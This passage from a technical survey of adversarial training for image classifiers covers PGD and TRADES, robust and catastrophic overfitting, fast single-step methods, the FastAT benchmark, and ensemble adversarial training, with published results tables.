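| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by more than 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy stayed above 99% at every value tested. The paper recommends values between 1 and 10 and uses 1 or 6 in its main experiments.

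TRADES also needs a different attack during training. The inner maximization searches for the altered image whose prediction differs most from the clean image's. At the clean image, this difference is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and an attack starting there would never move. The algorithm therefore adds a tiny amount of random noise before the first step. The second term of the loss, which measures this difference, doesn't use the correct label, so a developer can also compute it on unlabelled images.

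### How well PGD represents other gradient attacks

PGD can only find a local maximum of the loss, and a deep network's loss has many, so in 2017 it was reasonable to worry that an attacker with a better search would find points with much higher loss than those used in training. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. The final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

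The runs ended at different maxima. These were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the directions to them were nearly perpendicular to each other. There seem to be many ways to attack an image, almost all of them about equally effective.

From this they conjectured that PGD can represent every first-order attack, meaning any attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. If no such attack finds much higher loss than PGD does, a network that resists PGD should resist all of them. They compared this to cryptography, where a system only has to withstand attackers with realistic computing power. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist, but argued that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

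The networks trained on PGD examples resisted all the attacks tested better than people had expected from earlier work. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM, white-box | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| Strongest PGD tested, white-box | 89.3 | 45.8 |
| Strongest transfer attack tested | 95.4 | 64.2 |

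An ordinarily trained MNIST network of the same design fell to 6.4% accuracy under FGSM alone. On CIFAR-10, the strongest transfer attack used examples from a second network trained in the same way from a different random start. Examples from an ordinarily trained copy barely reduced accuracy, which stayed at about 86%. The CIFAR-10 figures were a large advance for the time, though Mądry and colleagues called that level of robustness "far from satisfactory".

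The conjecture has held up fairly well within a single norm, but PGD somewhat overestimates robustness. AutoAttack later reduced these two networks' accuracy to 88.50% and 44.04%, so years of better attacks lowered it by less than two points. The gap was wider in a more recent measurement of a ResNet-18 that Jin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with plain ten-step PGD. Its robust accuracy was 52.77% under 20-step PGD and 47.1% under AutoAttack.

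Part of this gap comes from the loss used in the attack. For a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, Jin and colleagues report 53.81% accuracy under 20-step PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss. Accuracy fell to 51.83% when the 20 steps used a loss based on the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong one, and to 48.6% under AutoAttack. All but one of AutoAttack's component attacks use gradients, so they are first-order too. PGD may well find nearly the highest cross-entropy available, but the model can still give the correct label at the point where cross-entropy is highest. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, makes this argument at length and proposes attacking and training on the class margin directly.

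Combining attacks also lowers measured robust accuracy because, as Croce and Hein note, two attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. Developers can use 20-step PGD to follow progress during training, but published figures should come from AutoAttack or something stronger, because a gap of five or six points is larger than most of the improvements that papers report.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

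In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely hurts, because networks can fit their training data almost perfectly and still keep improving on new data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training does hurt. After a certain point, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while accuracy on attacked test images gets worse, which they called robust overfitting.

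Their main example repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment by Mądry and colleagues, with the learning rate (the size of each weight update) cut at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy rose to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. A developer who kept the final weights would have lost about eight percentage points and used more compute. The same pattern appeared on other data sets, with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the rest.

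| Data set | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

The size of the drop on ImageNet is uncertain, because Rice and colleagues continued training a network that other researchers had released, and its accuracy varied a lot in the last epochs. They also found drops in ℓ2 training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared CIFAR-10 training with budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 and found the problem much milder at 2/255 than at the larger budgets.

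The training loss doesn't show any of this, because it keeps improving. The developer needs to set aside some training images for validation, attack them with PGD after every epoch and record the robust accuracy. This accuracy typically climbs slowly at first, jumps when the learning rate drops, peaks within a few epochs and then declines steadily. Early stopping means keeping the weights from the peak. The developer should train past the first learning-rate cut before deciding when to stop, because accuracy can climb so slowly before the cut that it seems to have levelled off.

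Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to choose which epoch's weights to keep. The chosen weights had a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best weights from any epoch. With 1,000 images the standard error is about 1.6 points, which is small enough to show an eight-point decline clearly but too large to rank two neighbouring epochs reliably. Choosing the epoch on the test set, as some papers have done, slightly inflates the reported result.

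Early stopping also changed how researchers saw several newer methods. Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES over plain PGD training had come from when training stopped. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, nearly ten points above the network by Mądry and colleagues. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of its schedule, it fell to 49.4%. When they stopped plain PGD training at its best epoch, on a comparable large network, it reached 57.7% under the same kind of attack. The comparison by Jin and colleagues suggests that TRADES still has a small lead under AutoAttack, with 48.6% against 47.1% for plain training on a ResNet-18.

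The usual remedies for overfitting worked less well than early stopping, which gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues tuned each remedy and trained the ResNet-18 to the end. Final robust accuracy was 44.8% with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and about 51% with either of two common image augmentations. Only extra unlabelled images combined with early stopping clearly improved on early stopping alone. With smoother learning-rate schedules, robust accuracy changed more smoothly during training but peaked lower. Larger networks raised both peak and final accuracy, but a gap between the two remained at every size.

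Robust overfitting is a gradual decline in robustness during multi-step training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes it from catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly drops from its peak to almost zero during single-step training.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of the decline. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* lists two common explanations: the network memorizes training images that it can't classify robustly in a way that generalizes, or training ends at weights where a small change would raise the loss sharply. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* instead attributes the decline to the min–max formulation with cross-entropy, and reports that training on the class margin removed it in its experiments.

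Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove that a simplified two-layer transformer can reach almost zero robust training loss and still have a low robust test error. In their model, one patch of each image contains a signal that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise. The result requires a signal that is strong relative to the noise and a perturbation budget that is small relative to the signal. The bound on test error weakens quickly as the budget grows. When the budget is half the strength of the signal, the exponent in the bound is a quarter of its value without an attack. This fits with the milder overfitting at 2/255, but real photographs don't divide neatly into signal and noise, and a developer can't use the theorem to decide when to stop training.

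### Regularizing the weights

If sharp minima cause part of the problem, changing how training handles the weights should help. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu and colleagues published in 2020, perturbs the weights as well as the images. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, then trains the network to perform well with the shifted weights. Averaging the weights over the course of training is another common approach.

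S²O, the method from Jin and colleagues, penalizes correlations between weights. They treat the weights as random variables and derive an upper bound on robust test error that becomes tighter when the weights are less correlated. Computing all the correlations in a deep network would take far too much memory, so they estimate the correlations from a layer's input activations and apply the penalty only to the last layer. S²O increased training time per epoch from 309 to 368 seconds, or about 19%.

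They tested several strengths of the penalty on a ResNet-18 with plain PGD training on CIFAR-10. The last column is the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images under 20-step PGD.

| Penalty strength | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Train–test gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.41 | 52.77 | 47.1 | 9.56 |
| 0.05 | 83.22 | 53.82 | 48.5 | 8.17 |
| 0.1 | 83.65 | 55.11 | 48.3 | 6.39 |
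| 0.2 | 83.43 | 54.59 | 47.8 | 5.68 |
| 0.3 | 82.89 | 54.24 | 46.5 | 5.12 |
| 0.4 | 82.54 | 52.92 | 46.7 | 5.49 |

The best setting raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 points and clean accuracy slightly. The gain under PGD is larger, at 2.3 points, but PGD is unreliable for choosing the penalty strength. At a strength of 0.3, the model is 1.5 points better than the baseline under PGD but 0.6 points worse under AutoAttack. The shrinking gap between training and test accuracy is also misleading, because much of the change comes from lower accuracy on the training images. Penalties like this should therefore be tuned using AutoAttack on held-out images, at least for the final candidates.

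The older method gains more. Jin and colleagues added each one to TRADES and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack on the same two architectures.

| Training method | ResNet-18 (%) | WideResNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.6 | 52.7 |
| TRADES + S²O | 49.5 | 54.1 |
| TRADES + AWP | 51.7 | 56.2 |
| TRADES + AWP + S²O | 52.4 | 55.9 |

AWP adds more than three points on both networks. Adding S²O to AWP gains 0.7 points on the smaller network and loses 0.3 on the larger one, but differences of that size could easily be random variation between training runs. On two vision transformers with plain PGD training, S²O gains between 0.6 and 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, and gains 2.2 and 3.4 points on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For a residual network on CIFAR-10, early stopping and AWP are the better-supported additions, and S²O is worth trying after those.

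## Single-step training and why it fails

Each step of a PGD attack takes about as much computation as a weight update, so training against a K-step attack takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Single-step training with FGSM only doubles it. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues note in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) that seven-step training of one CIFAR-10 network took about four days on a single graphics card, and that one group used 128 cards to train a robust ImageNet model. Many more developers could run adversarial training if one step gave the same robustness, but it often gives almost none, even though the training loss looks fine.

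### Two ways to reach a low training loss

Single-step training replaces the worst-case loss in the min–max objective with the loss at the one point FGSM finds. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible network can minimize this loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed change raises the loss much. It can also reach what they call a degenerate minimum, where the loss surface curves so sharply around each image that the gradient there points in a useless direction. FGSM then finds only harmless changes, and the training loss is close to zero even though damaging changes exist within the budget.

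Suppose an image can change along only one direction, by up to 0.2 either way. The loss is 0.10 at the clean image. To the right, it rises to 0.15 at +0.01, then falls to 0.05 at +0.2. To the left, it dips slightly, then climbs to 3 at −0.2. The gradient at the clean image points right, so FGSM jumps to +0.2, where the loss is 0.05, lower than at the clean image. Training on that example has little to correct, although the worst-case loss is 3. If the attack first moved to a random point, such as −0.1, the gradient there would point left, and one step would reach the loss of 3.

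Tramèr and colleagues turned this idea into an attack called R+FGSM. It spends part of the budget, α, on a random step and the rest on a gradient step:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ′ L(θ, x′, y))

The attack still needs only one gradient computation, and the total change stays within ε. They set α to half of ε.

### Evidence from ImageNet

They tested the argument on an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained on ImageNet, using a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. They also trained an Inception ResNet v2 network in the same way. The table gives error rates in percent, with ε = 16/256 for the attacks.

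| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 22.0 | 19.8 |
| Single step | 69.6 | 26.6 | 21.4 |
| Single step, transferred from the best undefended source | 43.8 | 36.3 | 31.0 |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3 | 58.3 | 41.6 |
| Random step, then single step | 80.0 | 64.8 | 37.5 |

Adversarial training almost solved the problem for Inception v3 if judged only by the single-step attack, which raises the trained model's error rate by less than five percentage points.

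This is misleading, because the transferred attack causes 36.3% error without using the trained model's gradients, while the attack that uses them causes 26.6%. This difference is one of the signs of gradient masking described earlier.

Adding the random step raises the adversarially trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, with no extra gradient computations and no larger perturbation budget. Since moving a short distance away from the image makes the gradient useful again, the misleading curvature must be close to the image. The random step also raises the ordinary network's error rate, but only by about 10 points, compared with 38 for the adversarially trained one.

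Against the adversarially trained Inception v3, a random step followed by a gradient step is a stronger attack than two gradient steps, so the first gradient step is worse than a random one. Against the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps are still stronger, so gradient masking seems less severe there.

Other measurements support the same explanation. A single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on the ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The average cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The trained model's gradients were also larger than the ordinary model's, which counts against the more benign explanation that its loss surface was flat.

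Training also weakened the attack. Examples computed on the ordinary Inception v3 caused 39.2% error on an undefended Inception v4, while examples computed on the adversarially trained version caused 31.1%. If the trained model had only learned to resist strong examples, the examples computed on it should still have fooled other models as often. Ensemble adversarial training, covered in the next section, reduces the incentive to weaken the attack.

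Adding the random step to the training attack didn't fix the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples. It classified more than 90% of such examples correctly, but only 18.0% of 20-step PGD examples.

### "Free" training and FGSM with a random start

Researchers kept looking for a cheap method that would also withstand PGD. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that one backward pass can supply the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. Their "free" adversarial training works as follows:

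1. Take a batch of images and add the perturbation left over from the previous batch.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep the gradients for the weights and for the pixels.
3. Update the weights with the first set of gradients. Use the signs of the second set to move each pixel by ε, then clip the perturbation to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch has gone through m times, then move to the next batch.

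Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total computation about the same as for ordinary training. Each image still receives several attack steps, although the weights change between them. With m = 8, a CIFAR-10 network reached 46.33% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts after 785 minutes of training. A network trained with seven-step PGD reached 45.53% after 5,418 minutes. On ImageNet, with m = 4 and ε = 2/255, free training reached about 43% in under 50 hours on four graphics cards.

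On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of free training falls as m increases, from 91.45% at m = 2 to 83.94% at m = 10. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, two-step PGD training took 3.46 times as long as free training, but the resulting model was 4.5 points more robust and had higher clean accuracy.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training works mainly because its attack doesn't start at the clean image. They went back to FGSM and changed its starting point:

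1. Draw a random change for each pixel, uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient there and take one step of size 1.25ε along its sign.
3. Clip the total change to the budget and update the weights.

This differs slightly from R+FGSM, which first shifts every pixel by +ε/2 or −ε/2 and then moves it another ε/2 up or down, so the final change is always −ε, 0 or ε. Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks with both methods, using ten random seeds. Robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with R+FGSM (standard deviation 36 points) and 86.21% with a uniform start and a full step of ε (standard deviation below one point).

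"Fast is better than free" reports 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 after six minutes of single-step training, while the original PGD training had taken about 80 hours. Most of that speedup came from a smaller network, half-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer epochs. With the same improvements, seven-step PGD and free training both reached 45% in about 17 minutes, so the single step alone made training less than three times faster. With somewhat longer training, PGD was clearly better, reaching 50.69% in 69 minutes, compared with 46.06% in 12 minutes for FGSM with a random start.

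On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, the new method matched free training's robust accuracy of 43% in 12 hours instead of 52, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, adapted the method to the ℓ2 norm by replacing the sign of the gradient with the gradient scaled to a fixed length. Training was about three times faster than with seven-step PGD. The models were more robust at small perturbation budgets but less robust at large ones.

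### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues also coined the term catastrophic overfitting for the sudden collapse in robustness mentioned in the previous section. The collapse usually happens within about an epoch, while accuracy on FGSM examples rises sharply. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records a typical case on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. FGSM accuracy rose so high because the FGSM examples had become almost harmless.

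They also tracked gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It equals one when the loss is linear within the budget, in which case FGSM finds the exact worst change. During the collapse, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. The model had apparently moved from the first kind of solution that Tramèr and colleagues described to the second.

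A random start only raises the perturbation budget at which single-step training collapses. In CIFAR-10 experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255 and the random-start version up to 9/255, but at 10/255 the random-start version also ended with 0% robust accuracy. Free training and two-step PGD collapsed too, at larger budgets. The risk is much lower at small budgets, and on ImageNet plain FGSM training didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

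Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure even in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small amounts of noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find individual filters responsible for the failure in deep networks.

Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought the model needs to train on changes of every size up to ε, because otherwise it becomes robust only at the extremes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every pixel change set to exactly −ε or ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety in the size of the changes seems unnecessary. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the total change smaller on average, and FGSM's linear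 approximation is more accurate for small changes. In support of this, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation, that the collapse is similar to a backdoor, in which a model learns to respond to a trigger pattern in its training data.

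### Spotting the collapse

The training loss and clean accuracy both tend to improve during the collapse, so a developer has to run a separate multi-step attack to detect it. Wong and colleagues attacked a single training batch with five-step PGD at the end of each epoch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. This check needs very little computation, but it can miss the collapse if the attack is too weak. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% during a collapse that ten-step PGD revealed clearly.

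Pan saved the weights every 25 batches and found that the sharpest part of the collapse took only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. The directions of the training attack and PGD had begun to diverge 200 to 300 batches earlier, and the cosine between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32. A developer who wants a warning before the drop therefore has to compare the two attacks several times per epoch. A developer who doesn't need a warning can more simply save the weights every epoch and go back to the last good ones.

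*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* describes another early sign of the collapse, in which the attack begins to produce a few training examples with a *lower* loss than the clean image, as in the one-dimensional example above.

### Preventing it

Stopping early preserves some robustness but gives a weak model. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, a model trained with plain FGSM and stopped before its robustness collapsed had 38.86% robust accuracy and only 71.14% clean accuracy. Reducing the step size works better, but the model then trains on smaller changes than the attacker can make.

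GradAlign, the remedy from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, targets the curvature directly. For each image it adds this penalty to the training loss, where η is a random change within the budget:

1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) )

The penalty is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction and one when they are perpendicular. With this penalty, FGSM training didn't collapse even at ε = 32/255, or over 200 epochs at a smaller budget. However, minimizing the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM and removed much of the speed advantage of using a single step. The penalty also doesn't stop robust overfitting, the slower decline described in the previous section.

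Later methods are designed to give the same protection with less computation. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes N-FGSM as starting from stronger noise and not clipping the result. AAER penalizes the abnormal examples that appear before a collapse. FGSM-PGI starts each attack using information saved from earlier ones, and NuAT penalizes differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images.

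### The FastAT Benchmark

The original papers on these methods used different networks, schedules and data, so their results are hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD training in one codebase. The fast methods fall into several families:

- plain FGSM and free training
- random starts: FGSM-RS (the method from Wong and colleagues), N-FGSM and ZeroGrad
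- other starting points or attack rules: FGSM-PGI, three methods based on universal perturbations (single changes that fool a model on many images), and SSAT
- penalties on gradients or outputs: GradAlign, GAT, ELLE, NuAT and AAER
- mixed approaches: FGSM-PCO, FGSM-MEP-CS, FGSM-RS-CS and LIET, which removes label information during training

Pan and Yao used each method to train a ResNet-18, or a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet, for 100 epochs with the same optimizer, batch size, learning-rate schedule, crops and flips. They allowed no extra or generated images. They added label smoothing, which makes the target labels less extreme, and a running average of the weights. For each run they kept the weights with the best ten-step PGD accuracy on held-out images, and they averaged results over three random seeds.

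The table shows the strongest methods and some familiar reference points. AutoAttack (AA) accuracies are in percent, and times are for CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AA | Time (s) | CIFAR-100 AA | Tiny-ImageNet AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36 | 50.49 | 7,027 | 26.90 | 19.77 |
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 | 6,954 | 21.44 | 17.04 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 2,937 | 14.41 | 10.20 |
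| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 | 2,605 | 26.64 | 19.88 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72 | 49.89 | 2,647 | 26.29 | 19.55 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54 | 48.64 | 1,824 | 26.20 | 18.74 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 47.99 | 5,612 | 25.37 | 17.87 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 1,941 | 24.86 | 18.79 |
| Free training | 75.20 | 44.34 | 1,979 | 21.76 | 13.51 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66 | 43.09 | 1,902 | 21.42 | 16.33 |
| Plain FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 | 1,996 | 16.62 | 14.87 |

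Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on which PGD entry they are compared with. Pan and Yao write that every method uses weight averaging, yet they list PGD with averaging separately, which implies that the plain PGD entry lacks it. Averaging adds about six points. The fair comparison is with the averaged version, which no fast method in the benchmark beats on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

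The remaining gap in robust accuracy is small. On CIFAR-10, NuAT is 0.4 points behind PGD and LIET 0.5, at about 40% of the training time. LIET is 0.3 points behind on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 ahead on Tiny-ImageNet, but three seeds are too few to establish these differences with much confidence. LIET sacrifices clean accuracy, though, with 50.47% on CIFAR-100 compared with 57.62% for averaged PGD. FGSM-PGI is more balanced on that dataset, with 56.61% clean accuracy and 0.6 points less robust accuracy than PGD, but it needs about four times as much memory on Tiny-ImageNet.

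Several methods are also unreliable. NuAT has the best robust accuracy of the fast methods on CIFAR-10 and the worst on the two harder data sets. ELLE averages 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25 points across the three runs. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD, the attack used to select the weights, averages 50.74% and varies by only 3.5 points, which hides most of the problem. LIET beats averaged PGD by 1.8 points under 50-step PGD but trails it under AutoAttack. A developer who uses a fast method should therefore train with more than one seed and run AutoAttack on the model they intend to deploy.

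Pan's later paper reports that the gap has closed completely. It combines a single-step method with a safeguard that checks ten-step PGD accuracy after every epoch and replaces the weights with their running average if accuracy has dropped too far. This works because the average changes slowly and can remain robust while the current weights collapse. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the safeguard, and none did with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack with the safeguard was 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, compared with 50.49% and 26.90% for averaged PGD, which needs roughly twice the computation. The safeguard failed with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well.

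These results need independent confirmation because Pan also led the benchmark, co-developed LIET, and took the comparison figures from the benchmark's released results instead of retraining the other methods. The evidence covers only small images and ResNet-18-sized networks, and the CIFAR-10 experiments use a budget of 8/255. The gap used to be much wider at larger budgets. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% for FGSM with a random start and early stopping, and 30.65% for ten-step PGD. For small images at the standard budget, a developer can now reasonably use a recent single-step method to save time, but PGD training with averaged weights is still the safer choice for a final model.

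## Training on examples made against other models

Single-step adversarial training fails because the model being trained can learn to weaken the attack used to make its training examples. Tramèr and colleagues designed ensemble adversarial training as a defence against transfer attacks. It avoids this failure by making some of the examples against other models, whose weights stay fixed.

### The procedure

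1. Choose a few networks that other people have already trained on the same task, and freeze their weights.
2. For each batch, pick a source at random. It can be any of the frozen networks or the model in training.
3. Replace half of the images in the batch with single-step adversarial examples computed against that source.
4. Compute the loss of the model in training on the whole batch, with the correct labels, and update its weights.

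With two frozen networks, about a third of the batches use adversarial examples made against the model in training. Half of all training inputs are then clean images, a third are examples made against the frozen networks, and a sixth are examples made against the model itself.

Because the other networks are frozen, the developer can compute their gradients once for the whole training set and store them. With three sources in total, only every third batch then needs an extra pass through the model to compute an attack. In their ImageNet experiments, Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the networks in memory, which limited them to batches of 16 images. Their Inception v3 network needed 280 epochs, compared with 187 for the earlier single-step version, partly because the batches were small and partly because the examples were harder.

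### Why the model can't weaken these examples

An adversarial example made against a frozen network doesn't change as the model trains, so the model can lower its loss on that example only by classifying it better.

Measurements on the finished models support this. On Inception v3, a single-step attack reached 7% of an iterative attack's loss after single-step adversarial training, 13% after ensemble adversarial training with two frozen networks, and 18% with three. Against the ensemble-trained models, two gradient steps also worked better than a random step followed by one gradient step, as expected when a model's gradients are informative.

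Tramèr and colleagues argue that robustness to the frozen networks' examples should carry over to other transfer attacks. They use a result from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one kind of data and are then applied to another. Informally, if the model resists the attacks it trained on, its error on a future transfer attack is bounded, provided that attack isn't "much stronger" on average than the training attacks.

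The formal version assumes that the model trains only on examples from the frozen networks. With high probability:

| error on training attacks − error on future attack | ≤ D + 2R + (a term that shrinks as the training set grows)

R measures how flexible the class of models is, and it also shrinks with more data. D, the discrepancy, measures how different the future attack is from the training attacks. It depends on the pair of models whose rate of agreement with each other differs most between the training examples and the future attack's examples.

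Suppose two networks give the same answer on 95% of the examples from a single training attack but on only 60% of those from the future attack. Then D is at least 0.35, and a model with 5% error on the training attack could have 40% error on the future attack without contradicting the theorem. The theorem describes when the method should work, but nobody can calculate D in advance because it depends on an attack that doesn't exist yet. Developers still have to test the method.

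### Results on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues tested their models with 20 transfer attacks. They ran five attack methods on each of three networks not used in training, and on the three combined. The table gives error rates in percent at a budget of 16/256, and the last column gives the error rate under the most successful of the 20 attacks.

| Model | Clean | White-box single step | Worst transfer attack |
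|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, single-step training | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, two frozen networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, three frozen networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, two frozen networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

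Compared with single-step training, training with examples made against two frozen networks lowers the worst transfer error by 6.8 points on Inception v3 and 7.5 points on Inception ResNet v2. It raises clean error by 1.6 and 0.4 points, respectively. This is a good tradeoff for a developer who expects only transfer attacks, especially on Inception ResNet v2, the larger network.

Adding a third frozen network lowers the worst transfer error by only another 0.6 points. It also raises error under the white-box single-step attack by more than 13 points, because the model trains on fewer of its own examples. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from using examples the model can't influence, and that variety among the sources matters less.

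The method gives little protection against an attacker who has the model's weights. Under stronger white-box attacks, error rates were about as high as they were after single-step training.

The transfer results also depend on how good transfer attacks were in 2017. Iterative attacks are the strongest when the attacker has the weights, but they transferred badly at the time, and the most successful attacks in the test were versions of FGSM. Attacking all three held-out networks together worked no better than attacking them one at a time. The 27.0% error rate is therefore weak evidence of what a better transfer attack could do.

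### The 2017 competition and later attacks

The NIPS 2017 competition on adversarial examples was the method's first outside test. Some teams submitted transfer attacks and others defences, and a defence's score was its average accuracy on examples from all the attacks. The Inception ResNet v2 model came first of 70 submissions in the first development round, scoring 95.3%, while the runner-up scored 89.9%. These scores are high partly because the organizers chose easy ImageNet images, on which the model's clean accuracy was 97.9%.

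Tramèr and colleagues then released the model, so later attackers could use its weights. Most of the final defences built on it. The final winner used a new denoising technique and also averaged 95.3% accuracy, but scored as low as 11.8% against some attacks. Another team randomly altered each image before passing it to the released model, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack. The competition ranked defences by average accuracy, which hid this difference.

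Transfer attacks then improved quickly. Some used momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps' direction and makes the search less specific to one network. Others computed gradients on randomly transformed copies of the image. Attackers also used several source models at once more often, because an example that fools all of them is more likely to fool another model, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). The same report says the share of examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

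*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) computed examples on four undefended networks together, without using knowledge of the defences. These examples fooled eight leading defences of the time at an average rate of 82%. By April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues had added a note to their paper that the best transfer attack reduced their most robust ImageNet model to 22% accuracy with a budget of 16/255. The strongest attack in their original test had left it at 73% with almost the same budget.

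*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports even higher success rates. An existing attack it tested, which combines momentum with image transformations, fooled three networks that were not source models 91.3%, 90.1% and 86.6% of the time. These networks are probably the released ensemble-trained models, which are common targets in this research. The paper's own attack averaged more than 98.6%, though that average includes source models.

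The theorem's condition did not hold, because the new attacks were much stronger than the single-step examples used in training. The 2020 note says that ensemble adversarial training still improves robustness to the newer attacks, but that its results are superseded by multi-step adversarial training, which researchers had by then scaled to ImageNet. This judgement is sound for the original method, which trained on single-step examples from a few similar networks, but it leaves open whether stronger examples from better-chosen sources would improve robustness further.

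### PubDef

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trains a model on examples made against other models. It assumes an attacker who can download any public model for the task and run any known attack on it, but can't train a model or send the target many queries. The defender keeps the target's weights and training data secret. Sitawarin and colleagues consider this setting realistic for tasks such as authentication, where one failed attempt can expose the attacker.

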